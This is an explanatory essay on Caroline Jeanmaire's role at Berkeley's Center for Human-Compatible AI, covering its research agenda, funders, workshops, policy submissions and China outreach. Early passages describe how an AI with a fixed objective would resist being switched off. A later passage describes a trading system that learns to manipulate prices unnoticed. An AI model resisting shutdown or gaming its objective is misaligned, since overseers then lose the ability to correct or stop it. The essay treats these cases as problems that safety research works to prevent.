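# Caroline Jeanmaire's work at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

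## The center, the post and Jeanmaire's path to it

Caroline Jeanmaire was Director of Strategic Research and Partnerships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's staff page, *Our People*, lists her in the post from 2019 to 2021. The center works on AI safety, particularly on how people can stay in control of AI systems that make decisions at least as well as humans do. Most of its members are computer scientists, but Jeanmaire came from political science and international relations. She led the center's strategy for partnerships and external relations, and researched how to coordinate internationally so that AI systems are safe and reliable.

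CHAI was founded in 2016. It is based at Berkeley, with branches at the University of Michigan and Cornell University. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig, leads the center. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020), which he wrote with the center's staff about its first four years, describes CHAI's aim as turning AI research towards "provably beneficial" systems, meaning AI for which one can prove, under stated assumptions, that people are better off for having it.

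Russell calls the approach he wants to replace the standard model of AI. An engineer who follows it gives a machine a fixed objective, builds the machine to pursue that objective as well as it can, and assumes that the objective is complete and correct. If the engineer left something out, nothing in the design makes up for it. The progress report's example is the software that selects what people see on social media and search engines, which Russell estimates reaches half the world's population every day. Its objective might be to maximise users' "engagement", and he blames it for a drift to extremes that has eroded civility and arguably threatens political stability. He asserts that effect on politics more than he argues for it, but his definition of the standard model doesn't depend on it. A system can do exactly what its designers asked for and still do harm because they left out something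 people care about, and a more capable system will do the same harm more thoroughly.

In CHAI's alternative, which it calls the new model, the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and keeps learning about them from human behavior while it runs. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Under the new model, a person reaching for the off switch is evidence that the machine was about to do something the person didn't want, so shutting down serves its objective. CHAI's researchers analyze this using assistance games, which are mathematical models of a machine helping a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know.

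The guarantee depends on the assumptions behind it, and Russell is fairly open about this. A machine that starts from the wrong assumptions can become convinced that it knows exactly what people want, and then it can resist shutdown. When CHAI's researchers first tried assistance games with human players, they found that real people were more complicated than the simple models of them. The basic game also has only one human and one machine, while the world has billions of people who want different things and will have many machines from builders who never agreed to cooperate. In 2020 Russell said the work of making the new model practical and safe was in its first phase.

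CHAI, a computer science center, wanted a director of partnerships because its success depended on persuading other researchers to abandon the standard model. Nearly all the world's AI research took place within that model, with enormous resources behind it, and a few dozen people in Berkeley were not going to outbuild the rest of the field. As Russell put it, solutions "are irrelevant if they are ignored", and he listed academic outreach and public policy engagement next to research as the center's main activities.

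CHAI was also small. In September 2020 it had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty and around 30 other graduate and postdoctoral researchers, roughly 25 of them PhD students, along with many undergraduates and interns. It had only 5 staff, so whoever led external relations would have had few colleagues to share the work with. CHAI also lists the psychologists Tom Griffiths and Tania Lombrozo among its faculty, which makes sense for research on inferring preferences from behavior. Its main funding came from gifts by organisations and individuals.

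### Earlier career

Jeanmaire earned a bachelor's degree in political science at Sciences Po in Paris, then did graduate work there and at Peking University. She also studied for a time at Tufts University and its Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy. Her degrees are all in politics, international relations or public management. She speaks English, French, Spanish and Mandarin Chinese.

Her first experience of international negotiation was on climate. She attended the annual United Nations climate conferences (COPs) from COP21 to COP24, as well as the technical negotiating sessions between them. For two years she was a Youth Delegate to the United Nations with the French delegation. These were probably the years of COP23 and COP24, since Foresight Institute's *Caroline Jeanmaire*, a profile that accompanied a later fellowship, places her with the French delegation at those two conferences.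 It is unclear in what capacity she attended COP21 and COP22.

She moved from climate to AI, becoming an AI Policy Researcher and Project Manager at The Future Society, a think tank that began at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. There she helped organise the first and second Global Governance of AI Forums, meetings on AI policy within the World Government Summit in Dubai. CHAI puts the attendance at over 200. At the 2019 forum she managed two committees, one on the geopolitics of AI and one under the heading of an "International Panel on AI". (The wording varies slightly between versions, and it's unclear whether the panel was to deal with AI or with AI research.) According to the Foresight Institute, she also published articles and reports on the geopolitics of AI, on how to get US and Chinese industry to cooperate, and on the results of a global civic debate about AI governance.

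Jeanmaire was already familiar with the subject of her research when she came to CHAI. She had spent several years around the international climate talks and had then worked on what an equivalent for AI might look like. Her biographies don't mention any earlier work inside a technical research group.

### The biographies

Most of the public information about the post itself comes from short biographies, which follow two main versions. One appeared with a short essay by Russell and Jeanmaire in a report on AI governance published in Shanghai in April 2020. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, made her its 2020 Fellow in Artificial Intelligence Governance and used nearly the same text with the paragraphs in a different order. The second version accompanied her talk at the EA Student Summit, a conference for students in effective altruism, the movement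 that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. CHAI's alumni entry puts that version in the past tense and adds a line about a doctorate at Oxford. The Blavatnik School of Government, Oxford's school of public policy, has a shorter biography that follows the second version closely.

| | Foresight Institute | CHAI alumni entry | Blavatnik School of Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on international coordination | First, as work at CHAI | Second, as work at CHAI | First, as current work |
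| Partnerships and external relations | Second | First | In the account of the CHAI post, without the word "partnership" outside the title |
| Title of director | Absent | Present | Present |
| Dubai forums | Both, with two committees in 2019 | Both, with two committees and the attendance | Both, no committees |
| UN climate talks | From 2015; French delegation at COP23 and COP24 | Youth Delegate for two years; COP21 to COP24 | Youth Delegate for two years; no conferences listed |
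| Master's level | Two degrees: international relations (Peking), international public management (Sciences Po) | One dual degree in international relations | One dual degree in international relations |
| Publications | Three subjects | None | None |

Some wording is the same in all three biographies. Jeanmaire's work at CHAI is "building a research community around AI safety and relationships with key stakeholders", and she "notably supported" the organisation of the Dubai forums. In the second phrase, the Oxford editors changed only the spelling of "organization", to the British form. This would be expected if Jeanmaire, or somebody at CHAI, supplied a paragraph and each host trimmed it, as usually happens with speaker and fellow biographies. The biographies' agreement is weak evidence, because all five appearances of the same sentence are one person's description of the job, probably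 Jeanmaire's own.

The differences between the texts are mostly harmless. A dual master's program usually ends in a degree from each university, so "two degrees" and "one dual degree" can both be right, though the subject of the Sciences Po half changes from public management to international relations. The order of the two duties also changes. In the Foresight text, Jeanmaire is a researcher on coordination who "also leads" partnerships, while in CHAI's entry she led partnerships and "also researched" coordination. The job may have shifted from research towards outreach during 2020, but an editor's preference would produce the same change, and a text for a fellowship in AI governance would naturally put the governance research first. Her title covers both duties if "strategic research" refers to the work on coordination.

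The Oxford version describes the coordination research as Jeanmaire's current work, in the same words as before, and the CHAI directorship as a past job involving community and stakeholders. She seems to have continued working on the research question after leaving CHAI.

None of these texts includes a result, such as a named partner, a sum of money or an agreement that Jeanmaire brought about. They also don't specify who the "key stakeholders" were. The phrase could cover donors, companies, governments or other AI safety groups. The biographies are decent evidence of what CHAI hired her to do, but they don't show how much of it she got done, or which of CHAI's many outside contacts in those years came through her and which through Russell.

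### Dates and later work

The firmest statement of when Jeanmaire held the post is CHAI's "2019 - 2021", which gives no months. She worked on the 2019 Dubai forum while at The Future Society, before she joined CHAI, so she must have arrived between that forum and the end of the year. CHAI still used the director title in a news item on 12 December 2020, and she left at some point in 2021. She therefore held the post for between about one year and a little under three. CHAI's people worked from home for much of that time because of the pandemic, which made it an awkward time to be in charge of relationships.

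CHAI's December news item, *Caroline Jeanmaire Recognized in 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics List*, announced her place on the 2021 edition of an annual list. Women in AI Ethics, a project of the Social Good Fund and the Oakland technology advisory firm Lighthouse3, publishes the list partly to recognise "rising stars" in the field. CHAI congratulated her on her dedication to safe and beneficial AI but didn't say which work had earned her the place. The listing strongly suggests that people in AI ethics knew of her by then, but it is weak evidence about what she did in the post.

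After CHAI she began a doctorate in public policy at Oxford's Blavatnik School, though neither Oxford nor CHAI gives a starting date. By February 2025 she was back at The Future Society as Senior Associate in AI Governance. She presented the results of consultations with citizens and experts at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank that helped to run the event. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* reports that the consultations drew on more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts. The Future Society led the expert consultation.

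This list leaves out the European Union's AI Act. The Future Society was involved in it, but the documented role is that of Nicolas Moës, its executive director. His profile for SCAI, a Singapore government conference on AI, *Nicolas MOES* (2025), credits him with work on drafting the Act and on building the means to enforce it. Jeanmaire's Foresight, CHAI and Oxford biographies don't mention the Act, but they also leave out her return to The Future Society, so the omission doesn't rule out a role for her.

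## Donors and the AI safety research community

CHAI depended on gifts throughout Jeanmaire's time there, and most of the money on public record came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It supported the center's launch in August 2016 with $5,555,550 over five years.

Its staff set out their reasons in Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. They wanted AI safety to become an established research field. Researchers who were curious about the subject would have somewhere to learn about it, and some might make a career of it. People already in the field could give it more of their time. A well-funded center at a major university would also help to make the work a normal part of AI research. The staff had been studying how earlier philanthropists built new fields, and their impression was that successful attempts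 very often included new academic centers. (This is weaker support than it sounds, because the failed attempts may have included just as many.)

Open Philanthropy was betting in large part on Russell himself. It knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks it cared about, and it thought he communicated well and had a good reputation across the field. Russell estimated that the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, less than even the first-year estimate. Russell had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defense research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he had, or would soon have, other uses for most of that. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF) for $7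 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the NSF's decision because the competition was stiff and it knew of no other funder likely to support the center soon.

Open Philanthropy published no list of reservations about the grant, but it did forecast a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a "reasonably good reputation" with at least one of its technical advisors. Although these conditions seem fairly easy to meet, the forecast doesn't necessarily reflect serious doubt about the center's quality, because both had to hold and slow hiring alone would have kept spending below the target. Berkeley staff also reviewed the text before publication, which may have discouraged blunt criticism.

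### The renewal and the smaller grants

Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2021, according to *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* from Good Ventures, a foundation that gives on Open Philanthropy's advice. The renewal is for $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the earlier rate. Open Philanthropy explained that more money, promised for several years, would let CHAI expand its research and student training. This explanation didn't evaluate the first five years or say how Open Philanthropy's 2016 forecast had turned out. Open Philanthropy was presumably satisfied, though, since it more than doubled its annual support.

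The 2021 figure was probably somewhat lower originally, because Open Philanthropy revised it in April 2024. Open Philanthropy had given CHAI over $17.1 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. Its three grants directly to the university now total about $17.7 million. If the forum counted the same three grants, the revision added roughly half a million dollars.

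The smallest of those three grants, described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, supported graduate students and postdocs. Other money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that works alongside university research groups. After talking to professors and students, Open Philanthropy concluded that CHAI could make more progress with engineering help, and it paid BERI to hire engineers. In November 2019 it extended that support for a year and added two years of support for CHAI. Open Philanthropy later paid for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator for it, and made a separate grant for interns.

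| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch of CHAI |
| Probably January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 over two years | Graduate student and postdoc research |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 over two years | Machine learning researchers, support for CHAI |
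| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 over five years | Research and student training |
| February 2022 | BERI | $1,126,160 | Computing cluster |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $500,000 over two years, later raised | Interns' stipends, software and computing |

Other donors gave far less. According to the EA Forum, by June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CHAI almost $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds a little more than $120,000. Open Philanthropy therefore provided about 95% of the three funders' total. Russell's next progress report, *CHAI Progress Report* (2022), described the center's backers as "independent donors" who shared an interest in its objective. They may well have been independent of CHAI, but the center would have been in trouble if Open Philanthropy had stopped giving, so a director of partnerships had an obvious reason to look for more donors.

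There is no record of Jeanmaire finding any of CHAI's sponsors or partner organisations, and the known connections are mostly with Russell. CHAI's *About* page lists its sponsors as Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a technology research center at the University of California. Two of the four were already funding Russell's research in 2016. The same page lists as partners the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, BERI, Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, and ICT4Peace. Russell was the Kavli Center's first director and sat on an advisory committee at the cybersecurity center. BERI had been working with CHAI since at least 2017, before Jeanmaire arrived.

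### What donors had to go on

On 12 June 2019 CHAI (2019) announced that Founders Pledge was recommending it to donors. Founders Pledge is a nonprofit whose members are entrepreneurs who promise to donate part of the proceeds when they sell their businesses. In *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Founders Pledge bases its recommendation on the quality of CHAI's research, its work to build a young field, and its influence on policy and public opinion. The evaluators thought CHAI's academic standing was especially valuable because many people found the subject controversial.

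Founders Pledge's opinion of CHAI was not really independent of Open Philanthropy's. The first reason it gives is that Open Philanthropy recommends CHAI. It deferred to Daniel Dewey, the Open Philanthropy employee who investigated two of the BERI grants above, on whether CHAI was helping the technical field grow. It cites Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant page for its claim about Russell's unusual focus on extreme risks. Founders Pledge is open about this reliance and discloses that Open Philanthropy had made it several unrelated grants.

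Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to give more and to give effectively, explains in *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI)* that it used to recommend CHAI because Founders Pledge did. It also counted CHAI's research output and Open Philanthropy funding in the center's favor. It later limited its recommendations to those of evaluators it had examined and chosen to rely on, and CHAI dropped off the list. Because the removal followed from this rule change, it is very little evidence about CHAI itself. Donors can still give to CHAI through its website.

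Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, wrote its December 2021 page on AI, drawing mostly on work by Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge. In *Research notes for “Beneficial artificial intelligence”* (Townsend, 2021), he said he was most uncertain whether extra donations to CHAI or the Centre for the Governance of AI would reduce the risks from AI. He thought it was unclear how tractable the problem was, and whether these organisations were short of money or of people with the right skills who wanted to work on it.

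His second reason seems right for CHAI in particular. He was writing less than a year after the center secured the largest grant in its history. CHAI's 2020 plans called for only "a modest expansion" in PhD students and interns, so a lack of money doesn't seem to have been what kept it from growing faster. But $2.4 million a year was far below the $7 million that Russell thought the center could eventually use. To work out what one more donation would have bought, a donor would have needed CHAI's budget and a list of what it was leaving undone.

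Founders Pledge and Giving What We Can both sent potential donors to CHAI's progress reports for evidence of its work. CHAI's message to donors on the Founders Pledge page repeats the opening of the 2020 report almost word for word, then offers to meet "new prospective sponsors". For that report, Russell and his staff listed papers, prizes and talks, and counted how much of their former students' work was relevant. They judged that 33 of the 44 papers Dorsa Sadigh, by then a professor at Stanford, had published since July 2016 were directly related to CHAI's research goals. These counts are decent evidence that people trained at CHAI stayed with the subject, though CHAI itself decided which papers counted.

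Neither the 2020 nor the 2022 report has a statement of income and spending. The 2022 report has a heading that includes "funding related info", but the text under it covers hires, visitors and workshops and gives no sums. Russell writes in the same report that CHAI added a postdoc, eight affiliate faculty and eight graduate students between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. But its opening pages repeat the 2020 staff figures unchanged, including the phrase "first four years", so a donor who compared them with the 2020 report would wrongly conclude that CHAI had not grown.

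### Building the research community

CHAI also did field-building: recruiting, training and connecting people so that the research field grows. In 2020 Russell gave four goals for this work:

- **Values-based community building:** connecting with researchers, in AI and outside it, who were starting to share CHAI's moral concerns about existential and other large-scale risks. CHAI hoped to give them motivation, moral support and sometimes a sense of belonging.
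- **Intellectual recruitment:** getting people in AI and other disciplines seriously interested in beneficial AI, and keeping them interested.
- **Legitimacy building:** saying openly, in papers and talks, that the motive was to reduce risk, so that other researchers would find it easier to publish and apply for money on the same grounds.
- **Engagement with other societal-scale risks:** bringing in ideas from work on other dangers, and strengthening a shared commitment to humanity.

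The first and third goals conflict slightly. A community of people with the same moral concerns is good for morale, but it can become insular, and Russell wanted the new model to spread beyond a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". CHAI handled this by sending most of its papers to the most selective mainstream AI conferences while keeping its main event private.

That event was an annual workshop for professors, students and other researchers with a strong interest in reducing existential risk from AI. It was invitation only, and CHAI drew up the guest list from past participants' recommendations, with some newcomers each year. Attendance rose from 30 in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the pandemic moved the workshop online. (Founders Pledge puts the 2019 figure at 85.) The fifth workshop, in June 2021, was also online and had over 150 attendees from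 more than 100 institutions, with 26 talks and six dialogues.

These numbers show a growing network, but it is hard to judge demand from them. The guest list was private, so attendance depended on how many people CHAI invited. The jump in 2020 also came when people no longer had to travel to California and CHAI no longer had to host them in person, which Founders Pledge estimated cost about $1,000 per person.

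Russell's evidence that the workshops mattered is that "a little over 50%" of the 2020 participants reported making significant changes to their work as a result. If all 150 answered, that is more than 75 people, which would be a lot for one online workshop. But he doesn't say how many people answered, how the question was worded or what counted as significant. Earlier guests had recommended the participants, so many were probably already moving towards AI safety, and they were reporting to their host. The report came out in September 2020, too early to know which changes would last.

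A self-report like this can show that many participants found the workshop useful and credited it with a change of direction, but not how many would have made the same change anyway. To measure that, CHAI would have needed to compare what participants were working on a year or two later with the work of a similar group, such as people whom past guests had recommended but who couldn't attend. The true effect is probably smaller than 50%, but the report doesn't include the data needed to estimate how much smaller.

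The rest of the program was more ordinary academic work, and its value is easier to believe in. CHAI ran two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary, with speakers from other universities and from groups such as OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its faculty had taught three graduate courses on the subject by 2020. According to Founders Pledge, CHAI took about seven interns a year, some of them students and others people in technical jobs who wanted to move into AI safety. Graduate students chose and mentored the interns, and reported that this also helped their own work. They valued the informal side of the center even more than the formal training, particularly mentoring each other and sharing a building with Berkeley's other AI researchers, which they lost when the pandemic began.

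Rohin Shah, a PhD student, started the weekly *Alignment Newsletter*, which probably reached more people than any workshop. By 2020 it had over 1,700 email subscribers, and its team of 12 had summarised almost 1,500 papers on technical AI safety.

CHAI also hoped to see similar centers open elsewhere, and contributed mostly by staying in touch with sympathetic faculty. Russell cautiously titles this item "Seeding the potential for more AI risk oriented research centers". He names people at Toronto, Stanford, Princeton and MIT, several of them former CHAI students or current members. Toronto was the furthest along. Four academics there had attended the 2020 workshop and were preparing a proposal, worth $12 million to $24 million, for an institute on AI safety and governance. Russell had no plans to report yet at the other three universities.

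### Jeanmaire's share

Russell mentions Jeanmaire once in his account of this community work, as an "EAG Ambassador" to six Fellows during EAGx 2020, a regional effective altruism conference. He doesn't describe her duties, but he lists the role under mentoring and explains that several CHAI students and staff acted as ambassadors for attendees interested in AI safety. Presumably she advised six people considering the field. It isn't known what they went on to do.

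The bigger claims, that she led the partnership strategy and was building a research community, come from her biographies. The 2020 report covers CHAI's first four years, and Jeanmaire was there for less than half of them. She arrived after Open Philanthropy made its founding grant and CHAI held its first two workshops, so she can't be credited with those. The 2020 workshop took place while she was director of partnerships, and the talks that led to the January 2021 grant renewal very likely did too. CHAI had a staff of five, so she probably had some role in both, but that is a guess from her job title, and neither CHAI nor its funder names her in connection with them.

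The 2022 report, which covers July 2020 to December 2021, adds little information about her work with donors and the research community. In it, Russell credits her only with a presentation on US regulation and a co-written report on the future of the economy. He lists no new director of partnerships among the hires, though CHAI may have left administrative staff off the list.

### Since 2021

The workshops kept growing after Jeanmaire left. Russell reported that the seventh, in June 2023 at the Asilomar conference center in California, had over 200 attendees and was the largest so far. In October 2022, CHAI also held its first workshop with government funding, from the NSF, for 51 people working on AI systems whose safety can be proved.

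Private money still supports the internships. According to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, which copies the funder's grant descriptions, the two-year grant for interns had risen from $500,000 to $1,050,000 by May 2025. The five-year renewal of CHAI's core funding would have run until January 2026, counting from its award date. CHAI still lists Open Philanthropy as a sponsor, under its old name, but the list is undated, so it doesn't show whether another core grant followed.

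## Governments, international bodies and China

CHAI reached policymakers through written comments, private advice, keynote talks and a workshop series with the World Economic Forum. Russell covers all of these in his 2020 report without naming Jeanmaire, but CHAI credits her on its news page with helping to organise the first workshop. Russell also writes that since CHAI's founding, work on governing AI had moved from writing "principles" to making policy.

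### Written comments

In 2019 the European Commission was trying out its Trustworthy AI Assessment List, a set of questions for organisations to check their own AI systems. CHAI replied on 29 November with *Trustworthy AI Assessment List* (2019), which uses algorithmic trading as its main example. A trading system that learns its own strategies might discover that it can profit by indirectly pushing up a stock's price and then selling. Each trade looks acceptable, and the operators may never notice the pattern. The draft list asked about attacks on a system and about unusual situations, but in this example nobody attacks the system, and the system itself creates the unusual situation.

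CHAI therefore proposed a new heading, "Alignment of system incentives". Developers would ask whether they had specified precisely what the system should and shouldn't do. They would also ask what harm it might cause by finding new ways to score well, and how its incentives would interact with those of other systems. They would test whether the people overseeing the system could reliably recognize bad behavior, and whether their tools could catch it when it happened too fast or there was too much of it for a human to follow. CHAI also recommended that a company consider insurance if a failure could cost more than the company could pay.

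CHAI's theoretical work had emphasised machines that let people switch them off, but in this comment the center warned that halting all trading at once could make a market disturbance worse. It suggested that a system might sometimes hand control to a "default safe AI system" instead.

These requests were modest, since they only added questions to a checklist, and it is hard to tell whether they had any effect. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the trial, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and the Commission then revised the list. The Insight Centre's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* identifies feasibility, content, structure and the relation to existing rules as the main areas for improvement. With so many stakeholders involved, even a close match between CHAI's questions and the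 final list would be weak evidence of influence.

CHAI asked for much more from the United States. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, requested advice on technical standards for AI. CHAI opened its reply by calling the standard model a mistake that exposes society to significant risks, then recommended new obligations:

- **Side effects:** Anyone deploying an AI system in the US would have to publish an analysis of its possible harms. CHAI compared this to the safety evidence that drug companies must produce and the environmental impact reports that builders must file.
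- **Research grants:** Funders would reward applicants for discussing risks frankly and penalise them for hiding risks. The National Science Foundation's "broader impacts" statement asked only about benefits.
- **Audits:** A company whose software had enough American users would pay an outside auditor to run a controlled study of its effects on them. CHAI's illustration followed users for periods of up to ten years and measured addiction, memory, attention and the ability to work with other people.
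- **Publication:** Universities and companies would set up committees or similar procedures to decide whether a result was too easy to misuse to publish. CHAI praised OpenAI for withholding the weights of its language model GPT-2, whether or not the model was in fact dangerous.

The audits would have been the most demanding of these, and probably the hardest to run. A social media company changes its product constantly, so a ten-year study would partly measure software that no longer existed. The shorter studies are more practical. A company can also randomise some things, such as whom it advertises to, which would help separate the software's effects from differences between the people who choose to use it. CHAI offered the details as an illustration, not a specific recommendation.

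No individual signed either of these submissions. Jeanmaire joined CHAI sometime in 2019, so she may not have been there when the center wrote them.

Jeanmaire was in the post in 2020, when CHAI commented on the White House Office of Management and Budget's draft guidance to federal agencies on regulating AI applications. The draft told agencies to consider ways to reduce barriers to AI development and adoption while protecting privacy, civil liberties and national security. Russell lists CHAI's comment but doesn't say what it requested or who wrote it. If CHAI still wanted what it had asked NIST for, it was proposing new duties to an administration that wanted to reduce barriers. Russell later credited Jeanmaire with a presentation on US regulation, which makes it somewhat more likely that she worked on this comment.

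In his 2022 report, Russell writes that CHAI "advised extensively on draft regulations in the EU and US". The extent of this advice is hard to check. The comments from 2019 and 2020 dealt with a self-assessment checklist, technical standards and guidance to agencies, none of which was a regulation of AI developers.

### Private advice and talks

Russell gave most of the private advice. His list of those he had advised includes the UN Secretary-General, the President of France, the British Prime Minister's office, Japan's economy ministry and the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI. Most of the American entries are connected with defense or intelligence, including the CIA, the director of DARPA and the Army War College. Andrew Critch, a CHAI researcher, gave presentations in Singapore to advise the Prime Minister's Office on how AI might affect the country. Russell also lists that office,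 so the two may have shared the contact.

The list is good evidence that senior officials were willing to hear from Russell. But it gives no dates or details of his advice, so readers can't tell a single briefing from years of regular work. Some of the contacts may also predate CHAI, since he was a prominent AI researcher long before 2016.

The keynote talks are easier to assess because some of their content is public. By September 2020, CHAI's faculty had received invitations to speak at four annual meetings of the World Economic Forum, and two invitations each from the OECD and the World Government Summit. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Speaks at Governance Of and By Digital Technology Conference* (2020) summarises Russell's talk to researchers and policymakers that November. He called for basic rights to mental security, and said institutions should consider banning reinforcement learning systems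 from interacting with people, especially without their informed consent.

A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. If the reward is clicks, it can get more by showing people what they already like, or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell worried about the second method. In its comment to the EU a year earlier, CHAI had said the questions it proposed would be particularly useful for systems that use reinforcement learning. Russell was now suggesting that some of those systems shouldn't be allowed at all, so his talks aren't a reliable guide to what CHAI asked for as an organisation.

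### The World Economic Forum workshops

Russell started the workshop initiative in April 2020 with Charles-Edouard Bouée, who sat with him on the Forum's Global AI Council. CHAI's *Professor Stuart Russell and Caroline Jeanmaire Organize Virtual Workshop* (2020) credits Russell and Jeanmaire with organising the first event. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of up to $50,000 for a workshop in the series. The money went to the Forum, not to CHAI.

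The workshops brought AI specialists together with economists and science fiction writers to work out policy recommendations for a prosperous future. More than 100 people attended the third, on 17 December 2020. Russell and Susskind (2021) report in *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* that over 150 experts took part in the workshops and interviews, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the novelist Ken Liu. The organisers asked participants to take seriously the possibility of machines that outperform people at essentially every task. In a survey published in 2018, the median estimate among AI researchers was a 50% chance of this within 45 years.

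The participants disagreed about what people would then do. Some thought people could fill their time with exploration, volunteering and self-improvement, and usually wanted a universal basic income to pay for it. Others saw a basic income as an admission of failure, because it rests on the assumption that most people will have nothing of economic value to offer. They expected people to work in services that people want from other humans, such as therapy, tutoring and coaching. Russell and his co-author, the economist Daniel Susskind, concluded that education and research would need radical changes in either case, since schools prepare people badly for both.

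The main product was the World Economic Forum report *Positive AI Economic Futures* (November 2021), which describes six futures. The difficulties in this table come from Catenacci (2022), a summary with the same title written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

| Future | Suggested policies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Widely shared prosperity in a much larger economy | Global taxes, redistribution, better unemployment insurance | A few billionaires could own all the significant assets |
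| Companies that build beneficial AI without excessive power | New ownership structures, updated antitrust rules | Digital technology tends to concentrate wealth and power |
| Workers who move into new kinds of jobs | Retraining, stronger safety nets | People who lose their jobs are often the worst placed to find new ones |
| AI that increases the demand for workers | Taxes on automation where necessary | Current taxes favor automation |
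| Safer and more fulfilling jobs | Stronger unions, workers on company boards | AI could bring more surveillance and harsher targets |
| Less work and more unpaid civic activity | Universal basic income | Many people get their sense of purpose from work |

A government couldn't pursue all six visions at once. Taxing automation to keep people in jobs, for example, works against a future in which machines free them from work. Russell and Susskind admit that the visions clash and that none is unambiguously achievable or desirable. The workshops therefore produced more a list of policy options than a program. The list was still useful if, as they argued, people were hardly discussing which future to aim for. They wrote in the month the report came out, too early to know whether any government would use it.

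Organising the first workshop is the most specific policy work that CHAI credits to Jeanmaire by name. Her share of the report is less clear. Catenacci lists seven contributors alphabetically, and the Blavatnik School of Government says that Russell and Susskind led the work while Jeanmaire contributed to the workshops. Interviews with 14 leading economists followed the workshops. The school also calls her "DPhil 2021", which suggests that she began her doctorate that year and had left CHAI by the time the report appeared.

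### China

CHAI wanted to help policymakers avoid an arms race in AI and to encourage Chinese researchers to develop the new model. In an arms race, each country fears the other will get ahead, so both have a reason to deploy systems before they know how to make them safe. A technical solution would be less useful if only one side adopted it.

The best-documented contacts were again Russell's. In June 2020 he spoke about lethal autonomous weapons at the World Peace Forum, a Chinese conference, on a panel with Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, two deans from Tsinghua University. Russell also reports an "extended meeting" with Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's national legislature. His book *Human Compatible*, which explains the new model to general readers, later came out in Chinese. He also joined the academic committee of Tsinghua's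 institute for the international governance of AI.

CHAI invited 24 Chinese participants to its 2020 workshop. Russell doesn't say how many came, but if all of them did, they made up about 16% of the 150 people there. In April 2020 the center also hosted an online meeting with the Tianxia Fellowship, but Russell doesn't describe the fellowship or say what the meeting covered.

Most of these contacts were with academics, who could help spread the new model. Slowing an arms race would have depended more on officials, and Fu Ying is the only Chinese political figure Russell names. Russell's position between the two countries was also a little awkward. He had advised American military and intelligence bodies, and CHAI had urged NIST to seek international standards "that will protect American interests". One of its examples was tracking where AI hardware is made and sold. A Chinese official could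 reasonably suspect that such a system would help the US hold China back. However, someone both governments will listen to is the kind of person who might help prevent an arms race.

Chinese interest in AI safety grew at about this time. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, dates the first public concern about frontier AI among China's leading scientists and policy advisers to around 2020. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence and technical ways to control them. The timing fits CHAI's efforts, but it is weak evidence of CHAI's influence because Chinese scientists had many other ways to learn about the subject.

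No source says Jeanmaire took part in the China work, but there are fairly good grounds for inferring that she did. According to the Foresight Institute's *2020 Foresight Fellow in Artificial Intelligence Governance*, she speaks Mandarin, has a master's degree from Peking University and has written on how US and Chinese industry could cooperate. She was researching international coordination and running external relations at a center with a staff of five. She and Russell also had an essay in a report published in Shanghai in the same month as the Tianxia meeting. She probably helped with that meeting or with the workshop invitations, which would have been ordinary work for someone in her post. There is less reason to think she arranged Russell's meeting with Fu Ying, since he was prominent enough to get it himself.

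### The forecast about EU rules

In 2020 Russell wrote that CHAI would keep working with the EU, whose policy process was "well ahead" of those in the US and China. He said commentators increasingly saw the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as a de facto global standard. He added that EU rules on AI safety might become one too. In 2019 CHAI had told NIST that the US seemed to lag behind Europe on transparency and accountability.

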